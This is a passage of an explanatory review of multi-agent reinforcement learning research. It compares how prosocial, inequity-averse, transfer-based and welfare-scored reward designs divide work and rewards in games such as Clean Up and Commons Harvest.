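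Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that leads agents to cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against selfish ones. These agents averaged 41.6 points with one another. Against a selfish agent, they averaged 26.2 points and the selfish agent averaged 30.0. They were therefore much harder to exploit than agents trained on the sum, though two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play.

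### Which rewards the studies compared

Two of the five experimental studies trained language models on individual rewards as well as a team reward. None of the five measured fairness to individuals, for instance with the worst-off agent's return or the Gini index.

| Study | Trained on own reward | Trained on team reward | Trained on estimated contribution | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
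| Piche and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Each player's average reward |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Group accuracy |
| *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* | No | Yes | Yes | Team accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes (by influence) | Team accuracy and each role's influence |
| Zarov and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Team scores, roles and behaviour |

Piche and colleagues come closest to measuring fairness, because they report what each player earned. But their game has only two players, with equal prospects, so it can't show whether a team reward would consistently favour agents that produce more. A study by He and colleagues compares all three kinds of reward in larger groups, but it reports scores only for the group's joint list, not for each member.

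Avalon-M1's training system could provide more detail because it attaches rewards to individual agents' tool calls. Adding these up for each agent would give a reward vector. However, the agent that submits a finished program may get the whole reward while the one that found its worst bug gets nothing. Like captures in the pursuit game, the vector would show who completed the task, and a researcher would need other evidence to find out who did the work or who benefited.

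## How do reward designs that mix self-interest and group interest divide the gains?

Adding other agents' outcomes to an agent's reward usually makes a group more productive than selfish training does, but the most productive designs tend to leave some agents with nothing. Penalising gaps in what agents earn can spread the work and earnings more evenly, though it can also make agents stop working or attack one another. Most of the evidence comes from small video games, where researchers can record what each agent earned.

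### Three games that tempt agents to be selfish

In a sequential social dilemma, selfish behaviour benefits the individual and hurts the group over many steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) requires that agents do better when everyone cooperates than when nobody does, and better than when they cooperate and the others exploit them. Selfishness must also bring more reward than cooperation when many others cooperate (greed), when few others do (fear), or in both cases.

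Clean Up meets this test. Apples grow only if some agent cleans the river, but an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning.

In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents have stripped never recovers. Each agent gains by eating quickly, even though the group would do better if everyone left some apples. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

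*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced Escape Room, a much shorter game. In the five-agent version, the door opens only if at least three agents pull a lever in the same step. Pulling a lever costs an agent 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door when it opens earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with two agents earning 10 each and three losing 1 each.

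### How each design calculates an agent's reward

Suppose five agents finish a game of Clean Up with returns of 10, 10, 5, 0 and 0. Let ri be agent i's return and mi the mean of the other four returns. Then mi is 3.75 for an eater with a return of 10 and 6.25 for a cleaner with a return of 0.

The selfish design is plain individual reward, ui = ri.

A prosocial agent also gains when others do. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used this formula for two players:

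ui = (1 − α)ri + αrj

They mostly kept α at or below 0.5, so that an agent would accept a loss only if its partner gained more. With α at 0.8, an agent would give up 3 points to hand its partner 1, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. For larger groups, a designer has to choose between the others' average and their sum. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, which compared several designs in October 2026, used the average:

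ui = ri + αmi

Social value orientation is a concept from psychology that describes how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target for the division of rewards. They calculate the angle θi = arctan(mi/ri) and penalise any distance from a target θ*:

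ui = ri − w|θ* − θi|

At 45°, the agent earns as much as the others do on average. At 90°, it earns nothing while the others earn something. The 2026 comparison used the angle φ to set weights instead of a target:

ui = ri + α(cos φ × ri + sin φ × mi)

Inequity aversion penalises gaps. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games:

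ui = ri − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead)

Both averages include every other agent, counting an agent as zero if it is not ahead (for the α term) or not behind (for the β term). Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt.

The table applies these formulas to the five returns, with α and β set to 1. The angles are 45°, and the penalty is 0.1 point for each degree away from the target angle.

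| Design | Eater with 10 | Cleaner with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 | 0 |
| Prosocial | 13.75 | 6.25 |
| Social value orientation, weighted sum | 19.72 | 4.42 |
| Social value orientation, target angle | 7.56 | −4.50 |
| Inequity aversion | 3.75 | −6.25 |
| Mean team reward, for comparison | 5 | 5 |

Training responds to how an action would change these rewards, so their levels matter less. If the eater gave the cleaner one apple, the eater's training reward would fall by 1 under the selfish design, 0.75 under the prosocial design and 0.25 under inequity aversion. It would not change under a mean team reward.

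The prosocial design is therefore close to a team reward but not identical. With α at 1, an agent's own apple adds 1 to its reward and another agent's apple adds 0.25, while a team reward weights every apple equally. The two formulas match only when α equals the number of other agents, which is 4 here.

Agents in a game receive rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at each step would make whichever agent had just eaten seem to be ahead. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running sums in which each reward fades over the following steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* used the same sums for all its social terms, so one apple affects the training reward many times, and even very small weights can have a large effect.

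The last family of designs lets agents transfer reward to one another. An agent's total reward is what it earns from the game, plus what it receives from other agents, minus what it gives them.

### The most productive groups split into eaters and cleaners

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested selfish, prosocial, social value and inequity-averse agents in all three games. Each agent had its own network and learned separately. The researchers tuned every design on three training runs and then reported results from eight new ones.

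The researchers also varied what information the agents had. Some agents received the others' true rewards, which would rarely be available outside a simulation. Others learned a model of their own reward and applied it to what they saw happen to their teammates. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can use their value to itself to estimate their value to another agent. The researchers either added the social term to the reward or used the estimates to change how strongly training reinforced each action.

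If the five agents in Clean Up divided the cleaning equally, the two poorest would do 40 percent of it.

| Design | Total apples | Poorest agent's apples | Cleaning done by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | Not reported |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 86% |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | Not reported |
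| Prosocial, estimates used to weight the update | 1,286 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion, estimates plus a forecast | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

The prosocial group with true rewards collected six times as many apples as the selfish group, but its poorest agent earned nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. Social value orientation produced a similar split. With a different weight, it yielded 1,710 apples (margin of error 499) and again left one agent with none.

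The prosocial formula explains this outcome. If α is 1 and a spell of cleaning makes six apples grow, which the other four agents eat, the cleaner's training reward rises by 6/4, or 1.5. Eating one apple in the same time would have added only 1, so training reinforces cleaning even though the cleaner eats none of the six apples. Once two agents keep the river clean, more cleaning adds little, so the other three have no reason to stop eating.

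McKee and colleagues found the same pattern earlier, in populations of 30 agents that played in changing groups of five. When every agent had a target angle of 90°, the populations produced a lot, but a small proportion of the agents received most of the rewards. The formula helps explain this too, since a cleaner that receives no reward has an angle of exactly 90° and so gets no penalty.

In Clean Up, populations with a target angle of 45°, which corresponds to equal returns, averaged a total of 1.1 points per episode, compared with 564 for those with a target of 90°. The angle depends only on the ratio between returns, so a group can meet the 45° target even if everyone earns equally little.

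### Why inequity-averse agents shared the work

The inequity-averse group that used estimates and a forecast divided the apples almost equally. Its poorest agent got 252 apples, close to the group's average of 271. The work was a little less even, since the two poorest agents did about half the cleaning. Total output was 12 percent below that of the prosocial group. The margins of error were 289 apples for the prosocial group and 93 for the inequity-averse one, so the output lost to sharing could be larger or smaller than that.

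The penalty for being ahead gives an eater a reason to clean. Hughes and colleagues argue that cleaning is the fastest way for it to reduce the penalty, because cleaning makes apples grow for others to eat. A cleaner that is behind can eat without this penalty. Both incentives push the agents towards doing some of each job.

Inequity-averse agents did much better when their comparisons included a forecast of what each agent would earn next. Without the forecast, an agent that has just eaten appears far better off than one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In Clean Up, adding the forecast doubled the output of inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates.

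The researchers suggest that seeing the true rewards hindered sharing, since the inequity-averse agents that saw them collected only 964 apples. But those agents also lacked the forecast, and the main results include no group with both, so the forecast may explain the difference. These reward designs also don't guarantee equal work. In Hughes and colleagues' own version of Clean Up, groups of five agents with the β penalty succeeded with two agents doing most of the cleaning.

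The cost of sharing also varied greatly with the size of the group. This table compares the prosocial design with the most productive inequity-averse version at each size:

| Agents | Prosocial: total | Prosocial: poorest | Inequity-averse: total | Inequity-averse: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 820 | 216 |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 1,353 | 252 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 1,069 | 116 |

With seven agents, the inequity-averse group produced 59 percent less than the prosocial one, so the 12 percent loss of output that came with equality among five agents does not hold for every group size. The most productive version also changed with group size. It used true rewards with three agents, and estimates without a forecast with seven.

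### Escape Room needs turns, and Commons Harvest rewards a monopoly

In Escape Room, selfish agents never learned to open the door. Prosocial and inequity-averse agents with true rewards reached the best total of 17, but the same three agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode while the same two escaped. Penalizing reward gaps between agents within an episode can't prevent this, because some agents have to pull the lever each time.

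The researchers therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes. An agent that had been ahead received less training reward for further gains. With this record, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, and the worst-off agent gained 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell to 13.1.

The agents lost points because they coordinated poorly. The ledger led them to share the burden but gave them no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step about 35 percent of the time, apparently regardless of what the others were about to do. If five agents choose independently at that rate, exactly three of them pull in 18 percent of episodes, which matches the observed rate. A fixed rota would keep the full 17 points and give each agent an average of 3.4.

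In Commons Harvest, a reward design meant to make agents care about one another left the worst-off agent poorer than selfishness did. Seven prosocial agents with true rewards collected 657 apples, three times as many as selfish agents, but one agent took about 560 of them. The poorest prosocial agent got less than one apple on average, while the poorest selfish agent got 28.

Prosocial agents that used estimates to weight their updates collected 416 apples, and the poorest agent got 8.5. When the researchers only rescaled selfish agents' own rewards, the agents collected 302 apples and the poorest got 31. This design had the highest Nash welfare of any in the game. An even division therefore doesn't prove that agents have learned to consider one another.

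### How inequity aversion goes wrong

If the penalty for being ahead is too strong, agents stop eating. With a running sum that keeps 95 percent of its value at each step, an apple that puts an agent ahead of all the others brings a penalty of β now, 0.95β at the next step, and so on. The total is about 20β if the others eat nothing in the meantime, so a β of just 0.05 cancels the whole value of the apple. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents with true rewards and a strong penalty harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs.

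The penalty for being behind can teach an agent to attack. Suppose two agents have returns of 5 and 15, with the weights that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, α = 5 for being behind and β = 0.05 for being ahead. The poorer agent's training reward is 5 − 5 × 10 = −45. If it hits the other agent with its beam, the returns become 4 and −35, and its training reward rises to 4 − 0.05 × 39, or about 2. Training therefore reinforces the attack, even though both agents lose points.

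Hughes and colleagues found that such attacks could be useful. In their harvesting game, a single agent with the α penalty could fine those that took too much, which made the others harvest sustainably. But the fines destroyed much of what the group gained. In the 2026 comparison, inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended Commons Harvest with an average total of −1,935. Each hit takes 51 points from the two agents combined, so they must have averaged at least 38 hits per episode. The totals varied greatly between runs.

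Agents with the β penalty have the opposite weakness, because others can exploit their restraint. Hughes and colleagues found that such agents resolved Clean Up only if they made up a large part of the group.

Inequity aversion also did badly when agents saw only a 15 × 15 window of the map. In Clean Up, where it had divided the gains very evenly, agents now collected no apples, or about 400 if they had memory. The estimates of other agents' rewards were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The researchers traced the collapse to the forecast of each agent's prospects, which was based on that agent's own small window.

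| Inequity-averse agents without memory, partial view | No forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 apples | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 apples | 0 |

The forecast helped agents share the work when they could see the whole map, but it stopped them from working when their view was restricted. Even the best of these four groups collected less than a third of the roughly 1,900 apples that prosocial agents with true rewards collected under the same restriction, though the poorest of those prosocial agents again got nothing.

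### Paying the agents that do the work

A designer can let an eater give part of its reward to a cleaner instead of giving agents a concern for others. If an eater earns 10 points from apples and gives 4 to a cleaner, the eater's training reward is 6 and the cleaner's is 4.

Agents do not easily learn to make such payments, because a payment affects the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* addressed this by having each agent learn how its payments would change what the others learned. In two-agent Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total reward was close to the best possible, although each agent was pursuing only its own reward.

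A cleaner that would otherwise earn nothing may accept any positive payment, so an eater that trains on its own reward has an incentive to find the smallest payment that keeps the cleaner working. According to the review in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, some researchers look for the smallest transfer that makes cooperation stable.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count such payments when measuring fairness. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* leaves them out, arguing that a cleaner receives only an extra training signal and never gets rewards from the apples themselves. This is the right choice if the payment exists only inside the training program. But if the agents are robots and the payment moves money between their owners, leaving it out would make a paid worker look unpaid.

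### When agents differ in ability or opportunity

All the agents so far could earn the same amount from the same behaviour. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could not. In one version of a harvesting game, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5. Agents could also zap each other with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps.

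Inequity aversion harmed the low earners it might have helped. They were always behind, so they incurred heavy penalties and eventually stopped moving, which left the remaining apples to the high earners. Under social value orientation with a target of equal rewards, the low earners zapped the high earners in particular, because this narrowed the gap. Both designs treated reward gaps caused by unequal opportunity as if the agents' behaviour had caused them.

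Demir and colleagues compare each agent with its own record instead:

normalised reward = (current running sum − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

The normalised comparison measures each person's outcome against their own worst and best possible outcomes. In one example with two prisoners, one gets five extra years for a previous conviction whatever happens. If both stay silent, that prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. Each outcome is two-thirds of the way from that prisoner's worst sentence to their best, so the comparison treats the two as equal.

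A second change lets the designer give a stronger social term to agents with more power over the environment, such as those with a wider beam. A third removes the need for constant access to everyone's rewards, because each agent keeps estimates of them and updates these from the agents it can see. With all three changes, agents of both types harvested more sustainably, and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners.

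Demir and colleagues want fairness to resemble a progressive tax, which takes proportionally more from people who can afford more. But such a tax depends on income gaps, and normalising the reward removes them. An agent that earns the most it has ever earned scores 1, whether that is 5 points or 15. A permanent cleaner that has never had more than one apple would therefore score 1 with a single apple and look perfectly well off. The method reduces pointless conflict over differences that agents can't change, but it may also keep real disadvantage from influencing training.

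*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested a milder difference, in which two of five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. Under every design, even when the agents saw the true rewards, these two ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice the return.

### Combining altruism with fairness

A prosocial reward encourages agents to work for others, and a fairness penalty discourages gaps. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* puts both into one formula, called AFP. For two agents with positive returns, it is

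u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

α is the weight on the agent's own return. If ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equality more strongly. For Clean Up, the researchers used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows how an agent with these settings would value three ways of dividing ten apples.

| Own apples | Other's apples | Weighted average (ρ = 1) | AFP (ρ = 0.2) |
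|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.68 |

With the weighted average, each agent most prefers that the other get everything, so an agent that never eats is content. AFP makes the equal split the best of the three splits for both agents. It applies the formula to the episode's remaining rewards, so a cleaner's evaluation doesn't depend only on what it has eaten so far.

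In the harder of two tests in Clean Up, the cleaning tool failed half the time. Both agents did substantial cleaning in nine of ten AFP runs, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion and none with selfish rewards or a mean team reward. AFP agents collected about 310 apples per episode, while agents with a mean team reward collected about 180. Under the team reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate about 97 percent of the apples. When the tool worked normally, AFP agents shared the cleaning in only six of ten runs.

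Too much altruism undid the benefit. Lowering an agent's weight on its own return to 0.1 made the division of both apples and work much more unequal, even with a preference for fairness.

AFP also did best in a two-agent harvesting game, with about 720 apples against 580 under a mean team reward, but every design divided the apples fairly evenly. That comparison used a single random seed. Nearly all the AFP experiments involved only two agents, so they do not show whether the method would avoid the problems that inequity aversion had in groups of seven.

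### Adjusting the update instead of the reward

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and change how an agent learns from them. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, each agent calculates two gradients, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the group's mean return. If the two are compatible, the agent follows a weighted average of them. If they conflict, the method, FCGrad, uses the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

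Suppose a network has two parameters, and the agent's own gradient is (2, 1) while the group's is (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product, −1, is negative. If the agent is earning less than the group's mean, FCGrad changes the agent's gradient to (1.5, 1.5), which still raises its own return and, for a small enough step, doesn't lower the mean. If the agent is earning more than the mean, the update becomes (−0.6, 1.2), which raises the mean without reducing the agent's own return.

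The paper gives a proof that every agent's return eventually converges to the mean. The proof assumes that conflicts keep occurring as long as a gap remains, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not hold. The proof has two other weaknesses. Updates shrink during training, so conflicts that recur but become rarer might not close the gap. And if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the conflicting part leaves nothing, so the agent doesn't change.

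The experiments are more persuasive. In Unfair Coins, one agent is green and the other is red, and 15 of every 16 coins are green. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. If both collect only their own colour, 16 coins give the green agent 15 points and the red agent 1. For equal returns, the red agent would have to take an average of 3.5 green coins, which leaves each agent with 4.5 points and cuts the total from 16 to 9. If the agents could share points, they could collect only their own colours and then split the total, for 8 points each. FCGrad gave the two agents nearly equal returns in this game, with a Gini index of 0.01, compared with 0.47 for agents trained on the mean team reward.

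In Clean Up with four agents, FCGrad achieved about the same mean return as a team reward, with a lower Gini index (0.22 instead of 0.56). Inequity-averse agents failed to learn the game in this study. In a harvesting game, they had a slightly lower Gini index than FCGrad agents but collected far fewer apples. The results are averages over four runs, and the researchers chose a different weight for the group's gradient in each game.

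### What each design observes, produces and shares

The output figures in this table can be compared only within the same game and group size. The designs differ in what information an agent needs during training. Training agents on a social welfare function is a separate approach.

| Design | What an agent needs to observe | Output | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own reward | 248 apples in five-agent Clean Up; no escape in Escape Room | Poorest gets 5 apples in Clean Up, but 28 in Commons Harvest, more than under the prosocial design |
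| Prosocial | Others' rewards | 1,530 apples in five-agent Clean Up | Poorest gets nothing |
| Social value orientation | Others' rewards | 1,405 apples in five-agent Clean Up, with large differences between runs | Poorest gets almost nothing |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | Others' rewards | 964 apples in five-agent Clean Up; negative total in Commons Harvest | Poorest gets 96 apples in Clean Up |
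| Inequity aversion, estimates and forecast | Others' observations and actions, with a view of the whole map | 1,353 apples in five-agent Clean Up; none with a partial view and no memory | Nearly equal with a full view |
| Normalised inequity aversion or social value orientation | Reports from visible agents | Higher than the ordinary versions when agents earn different amounts per apple | Less targeted conflict, but gaps in earnings can remain |
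| Learnt incentives | Others' behaviour and how payments change it | Close to the best possible in two-agent Clean Up | One agent eats and pays the other to clean |
| AFP | Others' rewards | About 310 apples in the harder two-agent Clean Up, against 180 for a mean team reward | Both agents clean in nine of ten runs |
| Conflict-aware gradients | Others' rewards | Similar to a team reward in four-agent Clean Up | Gini index of 0.22, against 0.56 for a team reward |

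## Can a team objective be written so that distribution matters?

A designer can make distribution matter in a single team objective by replacing the agents' mean reward with a score that gives more weight to gains for agents with less. Such scores are harder to train on than a mean, and they usually lead to a more even split but somewhat less total reward.

### Four ways to score a team

Let Ji be agent i's expected return, which is its average over many episodes. Four scores cover most of the research.

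| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximin | the lowest of J1, ..., JN |
| Generalised Gini function | w1 × lowest return + w2 × second lowest + ... + wN × highest, with w1 > w2 > ... > wN > 0 |
| Nash welfare | (J1 × ... × JN)^(1/N) |
| Alpha-fair | U(J1) + ... + U(JN), where U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α), or log x if α = 1 |

In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) set three requirements for a fair score. Swapping two members' returns must leave the score unchanged. Raising one member's return without lowering anyone else's must increase it. A transfer from a better-off member to a worse-off one must also increase the score, if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

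The mean fails only the last requirement. Maximin fails the second because it ranks (1, 9) and (1, 2) equally. The generalised Gini function meets all three, and so does the alpha-fair score when returns are positive and α is above zero.

The parameter α sets how much priority the score gives to the worst-off. In the example of the two delivery robots that share ten battery charges, the fast one delivers three parcels per charge and the slow one delivers one. The table shows the split that scores highest for each α.

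| α | Charges for the fast robot | Parcels (fast, slow) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sum) | 10 | (30, 0) | 30 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | (22.5, 2.5) | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | (15, 5) | 20 |
| 2 | 3.7 | (11.0, 6.3) | 17.3 |
| Approaching infinity (maximin) | 2.5 | (7.5, 7.5) | 15 |

At α = 1 the score ranks outcomes exactly as Nash welfare does. Maximizing it splits the charges evenly because the score is logarithmic, so doubling the slow robot's deliveries raises the score as much as doubling the fast one's.

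### The weight on each member's return

Suppose a training update changes each expected return slightly. By the chain rule, the change in the score W is

change in W ≈ (∂W/∂J1) × change in J1 + ... + (∂W/∂JN) × change in JN

Each member's weight in the update is therefore the derivative of the score with respect to that member's return. For the mean it is always 1/N. For the alpha-fair score it is 1/Ji^α. For the generalised Gini function it is the weight assigned to the member's rank, and maximin puts all the weight on the member with the lowest return.

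Training multiplies each agent's advantage by that agent's weight and adds up the results. Suppose two agents have returns of 1 and 9, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the first and +4 for the second.

| Score | Weight on the agent with 1 | Weight on the agent with 9 | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
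| Alpha-fair, α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Alpha-fair, α = 1 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.56 |
| Alpha-fair, α = 2 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.95 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Training on any of the first three scores makes the action more likely, while the others make it less likely. Nash welfare gives weights of 1.5 and 0.17, the same nine-to-one ratio as α = 1.

The generalised Gini weights depend only on how the agents' returns rank. They would still be two to one if the returns were 4.9 and 5.1, and they would switch abruptly if the agents swapped ranks. Alpha-fair weights change gradually with the returns and become equal as the returns do.

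### Average returns or single episodes

A designer can average each agent's returns over many episodes and then score the averages, or score each episode and then average the scores. The two methods can give different scores to a policy in which agents take turns. In the small version of Clean Up, one agent cleans and earns nothing while the other harvests 10 apples. The table compares two ways of assigning those jobs with a third policy that gives each agent 4 apples in every episode.

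| Policy | Average returns | Nash welfare of the averages | Average of each episode's Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent always harvests | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The agents swap jobs every episode | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal shares every episode | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

If a team objective scores each agent's average reward across episodes, the best policy is for agents to swap who gets the larger reward from one episode to the next. Swapping does as badly as permanent inequality if the objective instead scores each episode separately, because every episode is still unequal. For all four formulas, the score of the average rewards is at least as high as the average of the episode scores.

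Whether to measure fairness within each episode or across episodes depends on whether a later episode can make up for an earlier one. A robot's owner who earns nothing on Monday and double the usual amount on Tuesday may have no complaint. But if each episode is a day at a hospital, Tuesday's patients are different people, and good care for them does not compensate Monday's patients for poor care.

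Published methods differ on this. Zimmer and colleagues score expected returns, while Xu and Lemlouma score them separately for each starting state and then average the scores. Under Xu and Lemlouma's objective, the agents count as taking turns if chance during the episode decides who cleans. If the starting positions decide it, every episode counts as unequal, even when each agent starts near the river equally often.

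### Why these scores are harder to train on

When the team objective is a sum of rewards, eating an apple adds 1 whatever else happens, so an algorithm can learn the value of each step separately. If the objective uses the logarithm of each agent's total reward, an agent's second apple adds 0.69 and its tenth adds 0.11, so an apple's value depends on what the agent earns in the rest of the episode. In *[Re] FairDICE*, Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) note that this conflicts with standard methods, which build up a return from step-by-step predictions.

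The usual solution is to hold the weights fixed during each update. The algorithm estimates every agent's expected return, calculates the weights, makes an ordinary update on the weighted sum, and then estimates the returns again. This works if updates are small. Under maximin, a large update may help the agent with the lowest return but hurt another so much that the second agent now has the lowest return, and training can alternate between favoring one and the other.

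Estimation errors also matter more for agents with low returns. If an agent's expected return is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, its weight at α = 1 doubles from 10 to 20. The same error of 0.05 for an agent with a return of 9 changes its weight by less than 1 percent.

A return of zero makes the weight infinite and the logarithm undefined. Xu and Lemlouma avoid this by adding a constant, ν, to every return, so the weight becomes 1/(ν + Ji)^α. But the constant weakens the preference for the poorer agent. With returns of 1 and 9 and α = 1, the poorer agent's weight is nine times the other's without the constant, but only about 2.3 times if ν is 5.

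Many tasks have negative rewards, such as a penalty for the time drivers spend waiting. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply the alpha-fair score directly to such tasks, so they used the generalised Gini function, which only needs to rank the returns. Adema and colleagues tested a substitute for the logarithm, which equals log x when x is at least 1 and −0.5(x − 2)² + 0.5 below that. The substitute is smooth where the two pieces meet, and its slope at zero is 2 instead of infinite. In two simulated walking and hopping tasks, it worked about as well as the logarithm.

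### FEN and SOTO

Jiang and Lu introduced an early method, FEN, in 2019. As Zimmer and colleagues describe it, agents pass messages to estimate the group's average utility, and a controller in each agent selects when the agent pursues its own reward or does something else. FEN measures inequality as the standard deviation of utilities divided by their mean. This ratio can be low even when every agent does badly. FEN also assumes that all agents have equal access to resources.

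Zimmer and colleagues' method, SOTO, trains agents on a welfare score. Each agent has two policies. The selfish policy learns to maximise the agent's own reward. The other takes as input what the selfish policy would do and how neighbouring agents are faring, and learns to raise the team's welfare score. Agents follow the selfish policy less and less, and stop following it halfway through training. Starting with the selfish policy helps because an agent has to know how to obtain resources before it can share them.

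In one test, ten agents chased resources, and each catch made an agent larger and faster, so early leads grew. SOTO with generalised Gini weights achieved a higher total return than FEN and a higher return for the worst-off agent. In simulated traffic at nine intersections, SOTO had the lowest total waiting time and FEN had the highest.

*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) used generalised Gini weights with PPO and no second policy. Its agents had higher total returns than SOTO's, and higher returns for the worst-off agent, in both a small random grid world and the resource chase. Zimmer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that agents with a single policy did worse.

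The cause of this improvement is unclear. Siddique and colleagues write that they use the team reward to approximate each agent's reward. If all the entries are the same, generalised Gini weights have no differences to act on.

### Alpha-fair training with a guarantee

Xu and Lemlouma added alpha-fair weights to HATRPO and HAPPO, two methods for agents with separate networks. Agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents have made. A limit on the size of each change keeps the estimates reliable.

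An idealised version of the method provably never lowers the alpha-fair score, and it approaches policies from which no agent could raise the score by changing its own policy alone. These policies may still be far from the best outcome if reaching it requires two agents to change together. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and that agents see the full state of the environment. The practical versions replace some of the exact calculations with approximations.

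Xu and Lemlouma tried α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Higher values generally gave more equal results, but the HAPPO version became unstable at 1.5, with sharp drops in the number of apples in Clean Up. At high α, the update depends almost entirely on the agents doing worst. If those agents are stuck or explore badly, the whole team receives an erratic signal. Smaller updates only partly solved the problem.

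In Clean Up, the new methods collected barely more apples than agents trained on the sum. Xu and colleagues' earlier method, which lacks the new methods' guarantee, appeared to do better than both.

That earlier method uses what Xu and colleagues call a fair altruistic utility:

ui = log Ji + a × (sum of the logarithms of the other agents' returns)

The weight a measures altruism. At a = 1, every agent has the same objective, which is Nash welfare in logarithmic form.

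A prisoner's dilemma shows what the logarithm changes. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. Mutual cooperation is stable if neither player gains by defecting, which requires

a ≥ (log 5 − log 3)/(log 3 − log 1) ≈ 0.46

Without logarithms, the altruism weight a would have to be at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. The logarithm makes the partner's fall from 3 to 1 count more than the defector's rise from 3 to 5, so a smaller weight is enough.

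In Clean Up with seven agents, the logarithmic team objective yielded about three times as many apples as the sum, but Xu and colleagues got the most apples at a = 0.7. Of the values of a they compared, the fully shared objective (a = 1) gave the fewest apples and the least equal division, although its Gini index was only about 0.2. They suggest that credit assignment is still weak under the fully shared objective, though less so than under the sum, and that an agent that puts somewhat more weight on its own return has a clearer incentive to harvest.

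### Penalising gaps directly

A designer can also keep an ordinary reward and subtract a penalty for inequality. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this with a method called Fair-PPO. It compares two groups, such as patients with and without impaired mobility:

penalty = a × |gap in average returns in the last episode| + b × |gap in predicted average returns|

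The first term responds to past inequality and the second to inequality that the agents' value estimates predict. In a simulated hospital, three agents assigned patients to wards, sent escorts to impaired patients and moved doctors where they were needed. The penalty used the patients' returns.

| Training method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
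| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The setting with the smallest gap treated 35 percent fewer patients than PPO. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, because ordinary PPO treated only about 64 patients a day in another comparison in the same paper. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, with a larger gap. The gap doesn't measure how well either group did, so we can't use it to tell which hospital was better for impaired patients. One clue is that patients waited slightly longer for an escort under the setting with the smallest gap than under PPO (4.07 minutes instead of 3.94).

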